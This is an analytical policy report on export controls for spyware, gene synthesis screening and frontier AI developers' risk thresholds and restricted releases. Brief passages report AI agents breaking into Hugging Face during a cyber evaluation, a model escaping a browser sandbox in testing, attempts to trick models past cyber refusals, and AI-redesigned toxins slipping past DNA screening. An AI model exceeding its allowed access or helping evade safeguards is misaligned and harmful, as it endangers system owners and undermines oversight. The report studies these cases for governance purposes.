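A German bank or a private company in Israel can buy the product under the exception. An Israeli ministry generally can't, because the rule restricts government users in many countries. The exception makes some allowances for Israel's national incident response team and for police investigating certain attacks. In China, it excludes government agencies and most private buyers, though a private company may receive the product for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

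Even a sale to the German bank does not qualify for the exception if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the bank will use the product on a computer system without the system owner's permission. A penetration test and a break-in may involve the same software and steps, and differ only in whether the owner gave permission.

The bureau expected the rule to have a minimal impact. In 2020, companies made 980 shipments under the existing entries that the rule amended, and 120 of those, worth about $1.9 million, went to countries where the bureau expected exporters to need a licence. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argued that the exception depended so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow set of exports. Both may be right, because few sales need a licence but a company has to investigate every customer to find out which ones do.

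### The effect on spyware sales

The best public figures come from the European Union. Between 2015 and 2022, its members reported 7 to 25 licences or applications a year under the intrusion software entry. The 2017 figures also include refusals by type of product, with 16 licences and 13 refusals for intrusion software, compared with 168 licences and 20 refusals for equipment that intercepts mobile phones. If the two sets of figures are comparable, governments refused about 45 per cent of the intrusion software cases and about 11 per cent of those for interception equipment.

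This is decent evidence that the entry stopped some sales that year. It doesn't show whether the refused buyers found another supplier, or how many of the sales involved spyware, because some governments also use the entry for advanced testing tools and exploits. The EU's newer reports are more detailed, but they do not match refusals to destinations, and only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022 and 2023.

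Governments have also approved sales that drew criticism, and outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a licence existed. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, an investor in the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, claimed that NSO had received export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it.

The EU tried to close gaps in the list in 2021 with a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance products that could be used for repression or serious human rights violations. Bromley and Brockmann found no report of a government or company invoking it. A seller may also avoid the entry by keeping the spyware on its own servers and giving the customer access, because governments disagree about whether using software without downloading it counts as an export. Hackers for hire might not export anything, since they can do the work themselves and send only the results.

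A spyware company could also move to a country outside the regime. Of the 43 spyware makers Bromley and Maletta mapped in August 2025, 18 were in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, including 11 in Israel. The map shows only current locations, so it cannot show whether export controls caused any of the companies to move.

Moving would not necessarily free a company from the list's controls. Israel uses the Wassenaar list in its own law, and Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use the EU's version. Of the 18 companies, 16 are in countries that Bromley and Maletta name as using one of these lists, and the other two are in China. The mapping probably misses some Chinese and Russian companies, for which there are fewer sources. Still, most known spyware makers seem to need an export licence, so the control's effect depends heavily on how readily their governments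 grant one.

### The case for keeping the control

Human rights groups had wanted governments to start examining sales of spyware abroad. *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes* (Anderson, 2014), written with Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and others, called uncontrolled exports of surveillance technology a growing threat to human rights. Before the control existed, a government might not have known that a local company was selling spyware to a foreign police force.

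Licence applications create a record of such sales. Journalists have obtained some of these records through freedom of information requests, and Switzerland and the United Kingdom publish fairly detailed licensing data. Bromley and Maletta conclude that export controls and sanctions together have "yielded significant results" against the spread and misuse of surveillance tools, but they want wider coverage and more consistent enforcement.

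The entry also gave governments an agreed description of the product, which they have used in later efforts. In April 2025 states adopted a voluntary code of practice under the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools. The 27 governments listed as supporters in March 2026 had promised to consider human rights when licensing exports. Israel and India, home to 16 of the 43 spyware makers, were not among them.

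The researchers objected mostly to the wording, and the 2017 changes met many of their objections. But the flawed original entry delayed American controls for years, and security specialists could have pointed out the problem before members adopted it.

### What this means for AI cyber capabilities

An AI model that finds and exploits software flaws is also useful to both defenders and attackers. Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in time for it to be fixed, while spies used Anthropic's coding agent to look for ways in. A capability threshold might identify the models that deserve attention, but it could not separate defenders from attackers, because a model that is better at finding flaws helps both. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that governments are still unsure how their general software rules apply to AI models. Whatever they decide, a control-list entry for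 cyber capabilities would have to depend on who is using the model and whether they have permission to test the system.

A developer that hosts its model can check a customer's identity before opening an account and watch for signs of an attack afterwards. It may still struggle to verify that the customer has permission to test a network, since an attacker can claim the network belongs to his own company. A company that sells a copy of the weights has to judge the buyer before delivery, much as a spyware exporter does, and a developer that publishes the weights has no customer to check.

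## Gene synthesis companies that screen orders together

Companies that make DNA to order have run a kind of supplier regime among themselves since 2009. It is the closest precedent for AI developers that want to restrict capabilities together, because the companies compete for the same customers and no government set the regime up.

A customer, usually a university laboratory or a drug company, sends a DNA sequence to a gene synthesis company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Long products can contain whole genes. Short ones, called oligonucleotides, often have fewer than 100 nucleotides, the chemical units that make up DNA. Researchers use both for ordinary work such as developing vaccines.

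In 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available oligonucleotides, without starting from live virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe this as the moment the policy debate shifted. Building a virus this way still takes skill, and some specialists argue that hands-on laboratory experience is itself an important barrier.

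### The standards war of 2009

A few companies began checking orders in the early 2000s, but many did not. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company name and had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless, but the story embarrassed the industry.

Seven companies formed a first consortium that summer. They wanted to prevent misuse and to influence any regulation before something went wrong. A 2004 American law had already alarmed them. It made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime carrying at least 25 years in prison, and its definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably covered the one used in smallpox vaccine. A company might have helped commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

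An association of five German companies drafted a code of conduct under which software compared each order with a public database of DNA sequences and a human expert examined the closest match. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed using software alone to check orders against a prepared list of dangerous sequences. This was faster and avoided the expense of experts, but it was less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics pointed out that many companies already screened more thoroughly, and by September the two had withdrawn the proposal.

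On 19 November 2009, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron Biotech, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Their common protocol required expert review after all and closely resembled the German code. In the founders' press release, a GenScript executive said that real gains in biosecurity required "harmonization of screening and other practices" (ATUM, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*).

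Eight days later the American government published voluntary draft guidance that largely matched the protocol. Officials had been working on it since 2007, so the companies knew that somebody would write a standard if they did not. That probably made it easier for them to settle on the more expensive option.

### What a member does with an order

The customer gives a name, institution, address and other contact details. The company checks the name against official lists of people and organisations it must not supply, and compares the full ordered sequence with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and at least one large public database.

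Many matches are harmless, because dangerous organisms share genes with harmless relatives. So a human expert reviews each match and accepts the order, rejects it, or accepts it subject to further checks on the customer. If a laboratory orders a gene from a listed bacterium, for example, the company verifies the laboratory independently and asks what it plans to do with the gene. Since 2017 members have promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine institutions "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". They may report suspicious orders to the authorities, and they keep screening records for eight years.

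The database is the consortium's control list. It draws on American rules for dangerous pathogens, the Australia Group's list and other national lists. Governments had already spent years working out which organisms to worry about, so the companies could build on that work. Even so, the database took time to build. Members were still using their own databases in 2009, and the common one was in place by 2017.

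The consortium apparently has no counterpart to a denial notification or the no-undercut rule, so a customer whom one member turns away can try another. In 2004 George Church, a Harvard biologist, suggested a clearing house that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) similarly proposes a network in which companies could share information under legal protection. Customer lists are commercially valuable, and competitors that exchange them also have to consider competition law. American officials rejected a shared list of approved customers in 2010 partly because companies would have had to reveal their customers.

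### Revisions and market share

The consortium revised its protocol in November 2017, May 2020 and September 2024. The first revision required members to update the database every year and set clearer rules for checking customers. The second recommended screening mixtures of many different oligonucleotides. The third brought the protocol closer to new American guidance. Under the revised protocol, members may sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller only if the reseller identifies the final users and shows that they comply.

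When the consortium began, the biotechnology news outlet GEN reported that the five founding members produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) says the consortium has 36 member companies with about 80 per cent of the global market. Both figures could be right, since the industry has grown and new companies have entered it. But people may have kept repeating the 80 per cent estimate for 17 years without measuring it again, even as membership rose sevenfold. The figures also measure slightly different things, because a share of synthesised genes leaves out the large trade in oligonucleotides.

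Even if members do fill 80 per cent of orders, a determined buyer needs only one of the remaining companies.

Membership is also weak evidence of how well a company screens today. The consortium requires a company to show that it can screen when it joins but does not retest it later, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

### The cost of screening and the companies that avoid it

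*Screening State of Play* (2024) reports interviews with DNA companies about their practices. Three companies with in-house databases did not find screening too costly. The other established consortium members noticed the cost, and several said most of it was the time experts spent on flagged orders. Many thought the cost reasonable compared with that of producing something dangerous. Seven companies passed on to customers at least part of the cost of screening or of handling trade rules.

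The cost of screening matters more as DNA gets cheaper. If checking an average order costs $5, that is 1 per cent of a $500 order, but 10 per cent if competition pushes the price down to $50. A company that skips the check can undercut its competitors by that amount. When the American government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening had risen markedly as a share of the cost of making oligonucleotides.

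*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that everyone in the field has "a vested interest" in legitimate use. The industry as a whole does, because it would suffer badly if someone used mail-order DNA in an attack. But a small company benefits from its competitors' screening whether or not it pays for its own.

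Making screening cheaper is one way to reduce the temptation to skip it. SecureDNA, which began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, offers free software that compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so customers keep their designs secret and nobody can read the list. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, launched in 2024, also provides free screening software. Companies must still pay experts to review matches, but SecureDNA aims to reduce that cost by producing fewer false alarms.

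Bench-top machines make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the manufacturer may never see what the customer makes. The manufacturer can check the buyer at the time of sale, but the laboratory may later change staff or resell the machine. A gene synthesis company is much like an AI developer that offers hosted access, while selling a bench-top machine is more like handing over model weights, unless each job requires outside permission.

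### Do companies fill suspicious orders?

A group led by Kevin Esvelt at MIT tested the companies' screening by ordering fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The group placed the orders through an organisation that does no laboratory experiments and had them addressed to an office without laboratory space. Of 38 companies, 36 shipped multiple fragments, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Only one detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

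Consortium members did hardly better than the other companies in the test. Twelve of the 13 members shipped fragments, as did 24 of the 25 non-members, and with so few companies the difference is not meaningful. Esvelt stresses in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the material was easy to get even from companies that screen.

This result reflects poorly on the protocol, but the companies did not necessarily break any rule, and Esvelt does not put all the blame on them. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the published study, American regulations covered the virus's complete genetic sequence but not individual fragments. A company could therefore legally supply part of a virus that the law was meant to keep out of the wrong hands. The test used only one virus and one kind of customer, so it cannot show how companies would treat every suspicious order.

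Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Counting companies is stricter than counting market share, because a small supplier with careless screening counts as much as a large one.

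### The proteins that screening software missed

Screening software checks orders for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI protein design tools can produce a sequence that looks different from a dangerous one but may still work the same way.

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to redesign a known toxin. They sent the sequences to four DNA synthesis companies to see whether screening would catch them, and nearly all got through, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

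*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested several screening tools on variants that open-source AI software had designed. Its coauthors include Diggans of Twist and Adam Clore of IDT, two companies that sell to many of the same customers. The team roughly followed the practice of security researchers who report a software flaw privately, and worked on a fix with others in the field before publishing the full study in *Science* in October 2025.

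Before the update, the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins and missed thousands of variants. The team then developed and deployed software patches, "greatly improving detection rates" for the variants most likely to keep the original protein's function, according to the study's abstract. The study measured what the software caught, so it does not show how many of the missed variants would have worked in a living cell.

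The researchers placed the sensitive data under managed access, so others have to request it. This lets specialists check the work without giving everyone examples that got past the old software.

Competitors cooperated well to repair a technical weakness they shared. They had little to lose, since a better detector does not require any company to give up a particular sale, and every company that uses the software benefits. The patch helps only the companies that install it, and it may not help detect entirely new dangerous proteins, because it deals with variants of known ones. An expert who commented for the Science Media Centre called predicting new dangerous proteins "a significant future challenge".

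Another approach is to hide a watermark in proteins designed by AI. Google DeepMind has developed a proof of concept, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA company could use the watermark to learn where a design came from, if the designer's software had added one.

### From a promise to a purchasing rule

The American guidance of 2010 was voluntary, but a 2015 review found that most companies followed it. The review suggested that the government could bring in the others by telling federally funded researchers, who buy a very large share of the DNA sold in the United States, to buy only from companies that screen.

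The White House adopted the idea nine years later, in September 2024, when it published a framework under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The framework applied to federally funded purchases from April 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which put the framework's standing in doubt. In May 2025 he signed an order directing officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to plan how to cover research without federal money as well.

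They took 18 months. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The table's sources are Epstein and colleagues, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026).

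| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the screening | The company itself | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests screening services |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Bench-top machines | The seller checks the buyer | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited offline use |

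Violations can cost a researcher or institution its federal funding for up to five years. NIST will also run mock attacks on companies and screening services, which would fill a gap because the consortium does no retesting. But NIST may not have the money, since the policy makes its duties subject to available funding, and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the funding is assured, according to Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

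Endy nevertheless called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt told the same reporters that the policy would make misuse harder, but worried that a buyer could still divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only to new bench-top machines. The policy encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to take back or exchange the many machines already in use.

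The policy's largest gap is the private market. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A company with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to screen. NTI points out that, according to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip these precautions.

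### Why companies ask for a law

Large DNA manufacturers have therefore backed laws that would bind their competitors too. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would also provide for audits, a way to detect split orders without exposing customers' designs, and civil penalties of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A related House bill followed in August. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine and pass the two bills.

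A legal duty to screen works like the penalty in the two-supplier example, because it keeps careful companies from being undercut by competitors that don't screen. Large companies may also support such a duty for a less flattering reason. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could protect them from new competitors, since they can afford compliance more easily than small companies can. Companies can have both motives at once, and free screening software and clear public standards would make the second less of a problem.

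FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, alongside leaders of American DNA companies. Screening can stop some of the harm that a model's biological advice might lead to, at the point where a design becomes physical material, and the cost falls on gene synthesis companies rather than AI developers.

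The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027. Britain has published voluntary guidance. A New Zealand bill that includes screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

An American screening law could reach some foreign companies without a treaty, because they would have to screen to sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, assuming companies would also apply it to some of their other customers. China has no national screening policy, but two of its major manufacturers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the consortium and say they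 follow its standards. China has never joined the Australia Group, whose list the two companies' screening relies on.

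## How AI developers set thresholds and restrict releases

AI developers have no common protocol like the one gene synthesis companies adopted in 2009. Each large developer writes its own safety policy, tests its own models and decides for itself what to do when one crosses a capability threshold. The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Anthropic for part of its reporting process and Meta for some of its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But their thresholds differ enough that one company could stop work on a model that another would keep developing.

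### Biological thresholds

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred.

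OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can do all the work of making a biological threat without human intervention.

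Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. Both levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that trains its own models, sets two kinds of risk threshold. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, which marks intolerable risk, the developer should suspend its development or release. The laboratory applied these thresholds in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It found no model past a red line, but it could not rule out that most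 of the models it tested had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The American companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that people could already get from a 2023 chatbot therefore counts towards OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but not towards Anthropic's higher one.

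### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

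Google DeepMind has a single cyber level, which a model reaches when its help with high-impact attacks would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, though the company has restricted models because of their cyber capabilities.

### Who tests the model and who decides

None of the three American companies has a fixed pass mark like the 650 mm limit on centrifuge tubes. OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, and it can follow up by having experts attack the model or by running laboratory studies. Its biological tests cover five stages, from conceiving a weapon to releasing it. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give a warning before a model reaches the critical level. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for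 its board to approve them beforehand.

In each company, people then judge what the results mean.

| Developer | What crossing a threshold triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filters, vetting of users exempt from them, and security against theft of the weights; protection against more kinds of misuse at the higher threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
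| OpenAI | High: protections before release. Critical: protections during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | At a critical level, a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable, plus a recommended level of security | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

The people who decide whether to release a model all work for the company that wants to release it. Boards have some oversight, and outside testers sometimes take part, but neither normally has to approve a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises company frameworks for having "weak teeth" and notes that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

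The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an outside institute, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It has published most of its results without naming the models, so a competitor cannot learn much from the results.

### One model in three systems

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the classification depends on the company. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Astra then got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in browser software that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed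 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test and also found two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

OpenAI therefore puts Astra one level above Sol. Google DeepMind has only one cyber level, so it might assign both models to that level. Anthropic's policy would not classify either model, no matter how capable they are at cyberattacks.

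The biological thresholds could lead developers to disagree even more sharply. Suppose a model could help an experienced virologist create a dangerous new pathogen but was still much less capable than the few hundred best specialists. OpenAI's definition would make the model Critical, so the company would have to stop development until it had specified suitable protections. The model would not reach Anthropic's higher threshold. Even if it did, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse, with no automatic halt. Google DeepMind's classification may depend on whether the virologist counts as a "low to medium resourced" actor.

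OpenAI interpreted its own halt fairly flexibly. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training. It restarted a large run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

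In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI concluded that Astra's protections were sufficient, but it had to define "sufficient" at this level while preparing the release.

### When a rival releases first

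All three American companies allow for the possibility that a competitor will release a dangerous model with weak protections. OpenAI may then lower its own, if it can "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done and meets three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- Its protections remain stronger than the competitor's, and it shares information to support that claim.

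Google DeepMind's version is looser. When the company judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, because its own release would then add less risk. It may also apply weaker security to the model's weights for the same reason. The framework does not commit Google DeepMind to announcing such a decision or staying ahead of the competitor.

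Anthropic went further and reorganised its whole policy around the problem in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. If Anthropic relies heavily on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with them. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

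*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to retain promises it would not fulfil, but warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

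These relaxation clauses have the opposite effect to the no-undercut rule, under which one supplier's refusal obliges the others to consult it. When an AI developer releases a poorly protected model, its competitors gain a reason to relax their own protections, and they don't have to consult anyone. The clauses write into company policy the same reasoning as in the two-supplier example with a harm of 8, where a supplier that expects the other to sell does better to sell too.

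The clauses are still better than an unconditional right to relax safeguards. OpenAI's third condition would stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither could set its safeguards below the other's. But it would not stop both from lowering their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company in the market. Only the condition on overall risk prevents that, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

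Anthropic also commits to match or exceed its competitors' protections, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if it is clearly in the lead. However, it defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so neither promise applies to a model that is dangerous only because of its biological or cyber capabilities.

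### Project Glasswing and vetted access

AI developers had begun restricting their own releases before governments imposed restrictions such as the American export order of June 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to make generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model, because the policy has no threshold for cyber capabilities.

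Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

This arrangement partly solves a problem the Wassenaar members had, which was that they could not tell defenders from attackers by looking at the software. An organisation that maintains a program has permission to test it, and Anthropic can check who maintains each program. The method works less well for independent researchers and small security firms, who test other people's systems and may have no well-known product to show that they are legitimate. It also gives large technology companies, some of which compete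 with Anthropic, an advantage over everyone outside the programme.

OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got those first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users get a model that refuses many cyber requests and is backed by filters and monitoring. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The model alone complied with about one request in twelve, though the filters may catch some of those. Everyone who can use Astra is using a model that has the dangerous ability, whereas outsiders could not send requests to Mythos Preview at all.

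In 2024, Anthropic planned to vet partners for access based on their trustworthiness and how beneficial their use would be, and it keeps this plan on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Export officials use similar criteria to assess buyers. But each developer runs its own programme, so a security company that OpenAI turns down can apply to Anthropic. Some Chinese developers also restrict early access. A September 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of GLM-5.3.

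### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot vet or monitor users, but it can try to keep the model from learning something dangerous.

In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns patterns in DNA and can generate new sequences. They left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performed poorly on such viruses as a result. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, had removed some viral and toxin data from the training data for the public version of its ESM3 model.

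Anyone with a model's weights can try to restore knowledge that was left out of its training data. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, although the added data included no sequences from that virus. This ability was weak, scoring 0.6 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The experiment shows that leaving out data is not a permanent barrier, but it does not show that the altered model could design a working virus.

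Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, took a similar step in October 2026, removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, while its predecessor had scored 33 per cent (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

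The new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over its predecessor without the removal. It still gained 48, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The removal also doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If the tasks it now fails are the most dangerous ones, the change could matter more than the small drop suggests, but an overall score does not show which tasks the model fails.

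The removal probably had a limited effect because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. It may also have come late in training. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could only limit what the model learned in that later stage, and any hacking knowledge already in the base would have remained.

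Moonshot still gave up some performance that customers might have wanted, and Maier found its account of the decision unusually frank for a product launch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British AI Security Institute had warned that the cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot promised to publish the new weights by 4 November, and it cannot withdraw them after publication if the removal proves insufficient.

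### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing American developers have to a supplier group. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical reports on subjects such as assessing cyber threats. In one, it advises companies to write detailed scenarios that identify the attacker, the methods, and the stages at which a model's help would matter most. This advice is useful groundwork for a shared threshold, but each company still sets its own.

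In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models and protections, threats from people trying to misuse the models, and new capabilities of concern. A company that discovers a trick for getting past its filters can warn the others before attackers use it on them. The gene synthesis companies cooperated in much the same way when they repaired their screening software. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common scale for rating tricks that get past filters.

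A warning about a threat could resemble a denial notification if it identified a particular user. If Anthropic banned a user who had asked for help making a toxin, and that user opened an account with Google the next day, Google could act on a warning only if it included a way to recognise the person, such as a payment record or a verified name. The forum has not announced a routine exchange of notices about banned users, or a duty to consult the company that banned someone before serving that person. OpenAI publishes reports on some of the misuse it has stopped, but these public summaries rarely contain what a competitor would need to block a customer.

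Such an exchange would be harder to run than the governments' version. Export officials usually deal with a few orders from companies that have addresses and import records, while an AI developer has millions of users, some identified only by an email address. Automated filters make mistakes, and a user wrongly banned by one company could lose access to every leading model. Privacy law also limits what companies may tell each other about their customers. Limiting the exchange to serious biological or cyber cases that a person has reviewed would avoid some of these problems.

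### Competition law and joint restraint

AI companies that decide together to withhold a model lack the legal protection an exporter has when its government refuses it a licence. The exporter is obeying the law and has not made an agreement with its competitors.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can decide on its own not to sell a product, but if several competitors agree not to sell it, a court may view the agreement as an attempt to limit supply or protect their existing products. Companies that lose a private lawsuit under the Act can owe three times the damage they caused.

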